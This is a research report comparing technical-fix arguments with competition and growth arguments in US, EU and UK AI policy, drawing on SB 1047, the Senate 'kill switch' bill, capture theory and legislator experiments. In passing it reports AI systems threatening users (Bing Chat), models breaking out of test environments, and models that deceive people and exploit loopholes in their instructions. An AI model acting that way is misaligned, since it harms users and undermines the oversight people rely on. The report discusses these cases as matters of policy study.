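# How Much Promised Technical Fixes Drive AI Policy Compared with Competition Arguments

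## The question, the rival explanations and how influence can be measured

Since about 2023, legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have argued over whether companies that build advanced artificial intelligence should face binding safety rules. Some opponents make technical arguments, saying that researchers or companies already have the dangers under control or soon will, or that nobody yet knows enough to write a good law. Others argue from competition and cost, warning that rules would give China the lead or drive investment away. This report examines which of these arguments changes what governments do.

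In August 2024, opponents of a California bill used both kinds of argument against it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said that the tests and standards the bill relied on were underdeveloped, and that some of the guidance it told firms to follow did not exist. Two weeks later OpenAI (2024) also wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models, partly because a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over "countries like China".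 The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

The veto is consistent with both arguments and with several explanations unrelated to the merits of either letter, so it can't establish which argument persuaded him, if either did.

### Terms, and three technical arguments that differ

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) similarly described it to senators as ensuring that AI matches its designers' goals. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear.

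Preemption is a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption makes influence harder to measure because a new federal AI law can leave companies with fewer obligations than they had before, so its passage doesn't prove that the advocates of regulation won.

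Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes regulation serve that industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the formal theory to the economist George Stigler, who thought that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article also lists features that make AI prone to capture, including fast innovation and companies that know far more than their regulators. Both supporters and critics of AI rules allege capture. Supporters see it when companies talk legislators out of a bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw it in the rules themselves. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned that premature regulation in the name of safety would entrench the largest firms.

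A technical-fix argument is any claim that technical safety work makes binding rules unnecessary or premature. It comes in three forms, and people who use one often reject another.

The future-solution claim is that researchers will solve alignment in time, so rules or a pause are not needed. LeCun came close to a pure version of it when he told reporters, in remarks carried by 21st Century Chronicle, that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, yet engineers eventually made turbojets very reliable, and that the same would happen with AI. He added in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that making turbojets reliable had taken decades of fine tuning. The analogy supports his optimism better than it supports leaving developers alone, since aircraft makers did much of that work under mandatory certification. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses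 on catastrophic AI risk, gave senators the opposite forecast. He told the same Senate forum as Omaar that humanity was nowhere near solving alignment after more than a decade of work, and that a solution might take generations.

The present-safeguards claim is that developers' existing tests and protections already suffice. OpenAI leaned toward this claim in its California letter, which cited the voluntary safety commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House. A more recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page pact between President Trump and six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as Washington's answer to a run of alarming safety failures, under which the companies would police themselves with outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump's adviser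 David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the pact but called it only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws. It is an imperfect example of the claim because some signers saw the safeguards as a first step and did not claim they were enough.

The immature-science claim is that safety science is too young to write into law, so legislators should wait or rely on voluntary standards. Lofgren's letter is a clear example. She objected that the bill tied liability to whether a developer had followed tests and guidance that no standards body had yet produced.

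Each form is affected by different facts and has different policy consequences. When a model breaks out of its test environment, this weakens the present-safeguards claim but not the immature-science claim, which it may even strengthen. Better safety tests tend to weaken the immature-science claim, because they give legislators something definite to require. A legislator who accepts that claim can vote for research money and a standards institute now and for binding rules in five years. Existing safeguards, meanwhile, can be written into law. In a California State Senate press release, the backers of SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, presented it as codifying the safety testing that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. A finding that "technical arguments" had some average effect on policy would therefore combine claims that push policy in different directions, so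 most of the evidence has to be interpreted separately for each form.

### The rival explanations

The competition argument is that regulation would let a rival country, usually China, take the lead in AI. Technology experts made it as early as 2023, when they warned at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing that an American pause would only give China more power to develop its own systems, Fox News reported. Two years later, the race with China had become the dominant AI concern in Congress, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), whose author had testified at three hearings. R Street favours light regulation, which is a reason for some caution about this assessment.

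The growth argument is that regulation would reduce investment, jobs, start-ups or productivity. It does not depend on a foreign rival. Lofgren made it alongside her scientific objection, warning that companies might incorporate outside California or withhold their models, as Meta had recently done with some of its models in Europe. Speakers often combine growth and competition in one sentence, but the two arguments can persuade different people. A state legislator with AI firms in her district has reason to worry about them leaving for Texas even if she never thinks about China.

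A different kind of explanation is lobbying and money, in which the argument itself may hardly matter. On this account, officials respond to access, campaign donations or the threat of money spent against them, and would have done the same if the lobbyist had given a different reason.

Public opinion, child safety, states' rights and party loyalty also drive AI policy, though they fall outside the usual terms of the debate. Several of these push towards regulation or split coalitions that would otherwise oppose it. A member of Congress can fully accept the argument about competition with China and still want rules on chatbots for children, or refuse to let the federal government override her state's laws. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted stricter regulation than Republicans but that members disagreed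 widely within both parties.

### What it means to sway a decision

An argument materially influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Testing this means comparing what happens when people make the argument with what happens when they don't, with everything else the same. Only one of these ever happens, so researchers have to approximate the other. They can, for example, send legislators different messages at random, study what happens when an event weakens one argument but not the others, or use process tracing, which means testing explanations of one decision against the order of events, the drafts and the recorded reasons.

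The definition is strict, and it can give odd answers when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. The bill would have made AI companies build a way to shut down a rogue system. A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Paul said that Congress risked killing innovation if it acted before the technology was understood, which combines the immature-science claim with the growth argument. His reasons may well have been decisive that evening. But Kennedy saw "no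 appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, as quoted in WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). If he was right, another senator would have objected even if Paul had supported the bill.

Whether an argument changes a policy outcome also depends on the institution's rules. To stop SB 1047, an argument had to persuade only the governor. In a legislature, an argument can change ten members' minds without changing the result, if all ten were already on the losing side.

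Arguments can influence AI policy in three ways. Influence on the agenda decides whether lawmakers take up a subject and under what heading. R Street's analyst compared a May 2023 Senate hearing on "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" with a May 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race". Influence on content decides what a bill requires and whom it exempts, and influence on passage decides whether the bill becomes law. An argument can shape a bill's content without making it law. In mid-September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described it as unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill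 before the election.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Newsom's veto message illustrates the difficulty well because it is short and the arguments he had received are on record. He objected that SB 1047 sorted models by their cost and computing power and ignored how risky their uses were. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the public might gain a false sense of security. He wrote that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He never mentioned China, and he rejected the claim, close to what OpenAI had told Wiener, that California had no role in regulating the national-security side of AI.

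Judging by the text alone, Lofgren did better than OpenAI. She had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in Newsom's message. Both also used the phrase "still in its infancy", though Lofgren was describing safety science and Newsom the technology. Most likely, someone in the governor's office had read her letter, but stock phrases can also spread in other ways.

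That does not show that she changed his mind. A governor who had already decided on a veto, for whatever reason, would still need to justify it publicly, and could conveniently draw on a letter from a senior Democrat on the science committee. Scientific caution is easier to defend in public than worry about donors, and even a sincere reason may not have been the deciding one. The message's silence about China is also weak evidence, because a governor explaining himself to state senators had little reason to mention Beijing even if it was on his mind. Newsom also accepted the immature-science argument only in part, since he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He appealed to growth as well, opening with the boast that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and later warning about curtailing innovation.

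Lobbying also makes it hard to tell what influenced an official, because it can supply both the argument and the pressure. Two days after Lofgren wrote, the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), was publicising her letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it when it wrote to Newsom about the bill. OpenAI quoted it too, choosing her passages on prosperity and departing companies over those on science. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported from state filings that OpenAI and other technology firms had retained lobbyists who were working on the bill. An official who then repeated Lofgren's points might have found them convincing, or might have been giving way to the firms that kept sending them. The dates show that these groups borrowed from a legislator, when people usually suspect the reverse, but they don't show who had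 spoken to her office before 7 August.

No single document settles the matter, so the entries below list in advance what each explanation predicts for different kinds of record. These predictions are inferences from the logic of each explanation.

| Explanation | Hearings | Lobbying filings | Drafts | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-solution claim | Witnesses forecast that engineers will solve alignment | Requests for research funding | Research money, no duties on developers | "No" votes from members who trust the forecast, in any party |
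| Present-safeguards claim | Members cite company tests and pledges | Companies promote their own protocols | Self-policing, or company practice turned into law | Opposition to rules weakens after a visible failure |
| Immature-science claim | Calls for study and standards first | Support for standards bodies, opposition to liability | Delays, review dates, voluntary standards | Votes to postpone; opposition eases as tests improve |
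| Competition argument | Questions centre on China | AI rules listed beside export controls and defence | Preemption, national-security exemptions | Opposition in both parties, strongest among members most worried about China |
| Growth argument | Talk of jobs, start-ups and compliance costs | Small firms and trade groups active as well as large ones | Size thresholds, exemptions for small firms | Opposition strongest where AI firms are located |
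| Lobbying and money | Members repeat company wording | Activity rises before key decisions | Text matches company proposals | Votes follow money among members with similar stated views |
| Other drivers | Talk of children, voters and state authority | Little relation to spending | Child-safety clauses, protection for state laws | Party-line votes, or a states' rights bloc |

Many of these cells overlap, especially those for preemption. The competition argument predicts it, but a company that wants one weak rule instead of fifty would also ask for it, as would a start-up with no lawyers. Hearings do little to separate the explanations because members risk almost nothing by talking. Draft bills are more useful, since an exemption for small firms does little to help the US compete with China, and a review date in three years does little for a donor who wants no rule at all. US federal lobbying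 filings name bills and subjects but generally omit the arguments lobbyists used, so they are better evidence of pressure than of persuasion.

### Who makes AI law

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes and the president signs or vetoes them. Presidents also direct federal agencies by executive order, though R Street's analyst noted limits to what an administration can do this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models, has few regulatory powers. States write their own laws, subject to a governor's veto, and most of the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the country in the first four months of 2025 were state bills. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend it and must both agree.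 They made the AI Act this way, and the Commission now enforces its rules for general-purpose models. In the United Kingdom, ministers draft nearly all the bills that become law and can normally count on a majority in the House of Commons, so an argument against the government's promised AI bill can succeed inside a department before Parliament has any text to vote on.

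## Theories of how each argument could sway policy

Scholars have proposed several ways a technical or competitive argument could shape a law. Most of this work explains how influence might operate and gives examples. Little of it tests whether any decision would have gone differently without the argument, but researchers can at least use the theories to decide where to look for evidence of influence.

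### Safety work as a way of shaping law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) offers a detailed theory of how technical safety work could weaken regulation. It starts from a distinction the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA were fighting copyright law. Wu argued that people can reduce the burden a law places on them in two ways. They can avoid the law, by making violations harder to detect or by switching to conduct that has the same effect but falls outside its wording, or they can change it, which for Wu mainly meant lobbying. He classed computer code as a form of avoidance because the designers of file-sharing networks used it to try to escape liability.

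Yew and Judge find avoidance in AI too. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to link online advertisements to purchases in shops, and Google could say that neither company saw the other's identifiable customer data, the kind that privacy laws protect. Yew and Judge add to Wu the idea that technology can also change the law. A company that releases an open model, runs safety tests or develops an alignment technique gives regulators an alternative to binding rules, namely voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled fire to contain a wild one.

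An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter it. Companies link such releases to open-source software's record of innovation and ask for exemptions on that basis. Google did so in its submission on the EU's AI Act, and the final text exempts open-source systems outside certain categories, such as high-risk uses. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge point out that "open source" has no settled meaning in AI, so a company can widen its exemption by getting its own definition accepted.

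Yew and Judge's account of evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do, bears most directly on the technical-fix arguments. Developers tie these tests to if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company will add certain protections. Yew and Judge notice that companies describe the tests in their own safety frameworks as rigorous enough to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, but in letters to governments they call the science "nascent". Anthropic gave this as a reason for California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The first description is a present-safeguards claim and the second is an immature-science claim, but both favour letting companies carry on with voluntary commitments while governments help to develop better tests. That research in turn makes the commitments look more scientific.

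The two descriptions can both be true. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions, which the company can revise next month, and still be too rough for a statute. But a legislator who hears both from the same firm could reasonably ask why the firm can't at least report the results to a regulator. Government testing does not necessarily fill that gap. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, so its work may reassure the public without obliging anyone to act.

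Yew and Judge say little about promises that researchers will solve alignment. They focus on methods in which one AI system supervises another, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model checks outputs against written principles. They argue that companies present these methods as automatic, which hides the human labour behind them and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. Their example of influence is an archive unit of the European Parliament, which stated in its documents that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a system follows its rules. This shows how an office described a product, but not that any legislator changed a vote.

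Yew and Judge do not argue that these techniques necessarily fail to protect people. Even a sincere and effective test could take pressure off a legislature. The more important limit here is that the paper shows how influence could work, but not that it did. Its evidence is largely what companies wrote and, for open models, a legal exemption that matched a request. Yew and Judge did not trace how drafts changed after the letters arrived, and independent open-source developers wanted the same exemption for their own reasons.

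### Demands for more evidence

The claim that the science is too immature to act on is much older than AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "deny and delay" playbook from the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted research that cast doubt on the harm, then said that nobody had enough evidence to act. To show how little the language has changed, Casper and colleagues print three passages without attribution and ask readers to guess their origin. The passages come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter on SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom. They do sound alike, but this shows only that the argument is easy to abuse, since an honest scientist facing real uncertainty would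 use much the same words.

Casper and colleagues are more convincing about who holds the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the field's researchers. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not name, though it later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations. If companies hold much of the evidence and no law makes them release it, a legislature that waits for evidence may wait a very long time.

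Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and the US and the UK had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

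This distinction is relevant to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 sorted models by cost and computing power. Casper and colleagues agree that these can be poor proxies for danger, and they would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government stopped anyone from deploying a model. But they see almost no downside to requiring developers to register a model, since a mistake would only cause some unnecessary paperwork.

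Defenders of waiting can reply that early rules may lock in bad tests. Lofgren's objection to guidance that did not yet exist reflects a similar concern. Once a statute requires a test, companies build their procedures around it, auditors learn to sell it, and a busy legislature has to find time to replace it. Casper and colleagues themselves provide some support for this worry by citing a 2024 study by Ren and co-authors, which found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general capability. A law that demanded good scores on those tests could have certified the most powerful models as the safest. Haste also worsens a problem that *Law Proofing the Future* describes, which is that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

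This reply works well against a law that prescribes particular tests, but it is much weaker against a duty to disclose whatever tests a company already runs, because that duty does not lock in any test. A company may still object that disclosure will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the disclosed facts persuaded people.

The distinction also provides a rough check on motives. Someone who sincerely thinks the science is too young has reason to welcome rules that would help it mature, unless those rules have other drawbacks. A speaker who cites immature science but also opposes registration and incident reports probably has another reason, such as cost or distrust of regulators.

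### Promises that researchers will solve alignment

OpenAI made perhaps the clearest published promise of a solution. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at great scale. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

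OpenAI offered all this as a research plan. It admitted in the announcement that success was not guaranteed and said that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance. Two months earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, stresses how quickly the company's position changed, with OpenAI lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months after the testimony. By then OpenAI had ended the four-year programme, and it made its case to Wiener on other grounds.

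A promise like this could still influence legislators without anyone intending it, by making alignment sound like a project that will be finished by a set date. It could just as easily alarm them, because a leading company was admitting that nobody yet knew how to control what it hoped to build.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against regulation. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, and he treated regulators and sceptics as obstacles to progress. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses the manifesto as an example of accelerationism, the view that society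 should let AI develop as fast as possible.

Andreessen's position does not quite match the future-solution claim, which accepts that alignment is a real problem. He denied the problem in his essay, and the faith in technology he expressed in his manifesto was so general that it would also cover alignment. LeCun's comparison with turbojets fits the claim more closely.

Andreessen's case is also hard to use as evidence of persuasion, because his firm announced in 2023 that it would fund like-minded candidates and oppose those it saw as hostile to technology. One expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. An official who softened a bill after reading the manifesto might have done so out of concern about the next election rather than because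 the argument was convincing.

### The race with China

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) criticizes the competition argument in detail. He calls the policy it supports the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country delays or weakens safety rules until it has an unassailable lead, on the theory that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than near-term oversight could. He thinks the argument works by changing the kind of decision officials believe they face. They would ordinarily weigh the costs and benefits of a testing rule, but once they see it as a question of national survival, leniency looks like the only patriotic choice.

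Company interests explain why firms repeat the competition argument, but Abiri notes that many officials believe it and sincerely want security. He suggests that their belief may come partly from zero-sum bias, a tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. This theory of persuasion predicts that the argument would persuade people who receive nothing from the industry.

For the Regulation Sacrifice to make sense, Abiri argues, three premises must all hold:

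- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race.
- Getting to the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri uses figures from Stanford's AI Index to test how long leads last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the US had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. His figures probably exaggerate it, because scores on older tests bunch together near the maximum as models improve. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were still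 some months behind the American leaders, which supports his view that leads are short but doesn't suggest that they disappear.

Abiri's evidence that rules barely slow developers is more mixed. He shows that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months during a mandatory security assessment. This corrects the common claim that China leaves AI unregulated, but it also weakens his case, because six months is a long time in a field where leads last for months. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. He also draws on finance, where firms that tested products under a British regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. But supervised trials of financial products are weak evidence of what mandatory tests would cost a frontier developer.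 He also concedes that badly designed rules can do real damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and fell hardest on small banks.

On security, Abiri argues that deregulation first makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then spreads the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and finally leaves governments with systems that nobody can control. Much of this argument depends on forecasts. Someone who accepts all of it but thinks China would build the same systems anyway could still want to build them first.

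Some people regard a lead over China as a safety measure in itself, and Abiri sets out several serious arguments for this view before rejecting them. A democracy that builds the most powerful systems first can embed its values before authoritarian governments embed theirs. Alignment researchers need access to the most advanced models because they learn by watching those models fail. Safety discoveries tend to spread to everyone, so a country that slows down to make them loses ground while its rivals benefit without slowing down. It also helps the case for a lead that a developer a year ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model, while one a week ahead probably can't.

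Abiri replies that models leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023, so a rival can take and modify the leader's model. He adds that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes in their instructions, and still lack a theory of how to prevent either. He also answers the concern that rules would slow research by citing biologists in the 1970s, who paused work on recombinant DNA, agreed on containment levels at the 1975 Asilomar conference and then carried on safely for decades.

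These replies don't fully answer the point about having time to spare. If models leak, that is partly a reason to guard them better. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. A company with close domestic competitors has little incentive to do this alone, and might do so only if a law made its competitors stop too. So the view that a lead is a safety measure supports protecting the lead from China, but also seems to require some domestic rules.

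The competition argument can support regulation. Abiri notes that US officials who reject a global pause still back export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Concern about theft is also a reason to require security for model weights. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI warned about China and urged government and industry to work more closely on security, including on federal capacity to assess powerful models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, cited the same rivalry in 2023 when he launched a framework for AI legislation, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise "set the rules of the game". A researcher who counted every mention of China as opposition to regulation would misclassify all of these examples.

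The competition argument can also change a policy's purpose without stopping the policy. According to the AI Now Institute, the National AI Research Resource, a programme of public computing power for researchers, began as a counterweight to the big companies, and the Biden administration later recast it as a project for national competitiveness. Abiri documents how often officials and companies use the argument to oppose rules, but this does not show that it decides votes. In his most extreme example, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the US would otherwise lose the race, but Congress did not enact the ban.

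### Capture, with or without persuasion

Under capture theory, an argument may persuade nobody and merely accompany the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest. So an industry has not captured a government if it persuades the government to adopt a good policy, or if it lobbies for a bad one and fails.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, academia and civil society, mostly in the US, about how companies were trying to influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. Control of information, such as withholding details of how a company trained a model, came up in nine. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel at that time.

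Many of these channels carry the arguments already described. Experts said companies regularly told policymakers that the US had to avoid regulation to win an arms race with China. They also said firms publicised their own safety practices, which then became the starting point for any discussion of rules. One former congressional staffer said companies liked to fight over technical details, where they knew far more than anyone else. Executives also appealed to status, contrasting "builders", who supposedly understood AI and so did not fear it, with outside experts they portrayed as outdated. This last appeal could work even if officials never assessed the technical claim, because it relies on deference to a person.

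The interview counts show which channels experts had in mind but don't measure how strong each channel was. Wei and colleagues gave interviewees a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The low figure for donations dates from early 2024 and may not apply to later election cycles.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This is some evidence against LeCun's fear that safety rules would entrench the largest firms, though a small company that builds on other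 firms' models might see it differently. Opponents of a central regulator also argue that it could be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could gain influence over such a body, and that teachers, lawyers, health companies and others whose income AI threatens would also have interests at stake.

More recently, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news articles about large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns, similar to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show that companies use these methods, but journalists rarely know what an official would have done without them.

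The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned for years against inferring capture from a result an industry likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of scholars have found correlations between industry interests and government decisions, yet still struggle to show that capture exists or how far it goes. By their standard, as New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* explains, a researcher must show both that regulated firms got their way and that regulators abandoned the public interest at the industry's behest. Carpenter and his co-editor, David Moss, concede that probably no case meets this test without controversy. Carpenter has separately pointed to the lack of agreed measures of capture and of qualified people to apply them without bias.

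The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* divides proof of capture into influence, benefit to the industry and harm to the public, and finds difficulties in each. For example, if lobbying reduces the cost of a new rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than it would have been without lobbying but still worse off than it was before the rule.

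Proof that industry pressure caused Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 would not be enough to establish regulatory capture. A critic would also have to show that signing the bill would have served the public better. Someone asking only why Newsom vetoed the bill does not need to show this.

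## Field experiments and surveys with legislators and officials

Political scientists have run several experiments in which they randomly chose which American legislators and officials received certain information or arguments. A large enough difference in later behaviour between the groups can therefore be attributed to the message. One experiment was about AI, but it measured interest in the subject rather than support for any bill.

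### An experiment with competition and ethics messages

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each office received one of six messages at random, which combined one of three kinds of content with a frame that stressed either technological competition or ethics. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet or, for the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The story in the competition frame described growing rivalry between the US and China, and the one in the ethics frame described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

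Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in an office clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), they reported that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 of every 100 would have engaged with expert information or a story. Legislators engaged as much with the ethics frame as with the competition frame, whatever their party.

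This result is evidence against the idea that rivalry with China especially attracts legislators' attention. But we can infer little from it about the competition argument that opponents of regulation use. The competition emails covered both economic and geopolitical consequences, so they mixed rivalry with growth. And a story about China's progress is different from the claim that rules would let China win, so clicking on it doesn't imply opposition to regulation.

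A click also takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a vote, so at most the experiment shows influence on the agenda. Because none of the six messages promised a technical fix, we can't use the results to compare technical arguments with competitive ones. The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few legislators had reason to hold a firm view on AI.

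Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and in legislatures with more resources and staff. The first pattern suggests the emails worked best on people still learning about AI. Legislators who have since sat through hearings and voted on AI bills may respond less to any introductory message, or mainly to messages that match their existing views.

### The same information from different people

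Experiments on other subjects come closer to measuring policy positions. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether neutral research changes legislators' support for real bills. He worked with a veterans' caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature. As he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 bills and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four of the bills chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills he had covered with their positions on the rest.

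The briefings raised cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a bill, by 60% over the baseline, or about five percentage points. Most briefings presented the bills favorably, but one pointed out a drafting flaw in a bill, and the legislators who heard it became less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This suggests that legislators were responding to what they heard and weren't just being polite to a caucus that had given them attention.

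Zelizer also found that information pushed legislators further apart, because the research persuaded those already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. If legislators respond the same way on AI, a technical argument against regulation might mostly strengthen opposition among members who already disliked the bill, though that could still matter in a close vote.

The sender may matter as much as the content. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three people who lobbied on real legislation. For one experiment, they returned to a Southern legislature and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. They randomly assigned some legislators to be briefed in person by a disabled veteran who regularly lobbied there, and others to get the same information from a caucus staff member.

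The staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about four points. The raw gap was over ten points, but part of that arose because two popular bills happened to go disproportionately to the staff member. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he was well known in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility.

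That reading is plausible, but the sample was small. The advocate's assignment covered only 96 legislator-bill pairs (24 legislators with four bills each), so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

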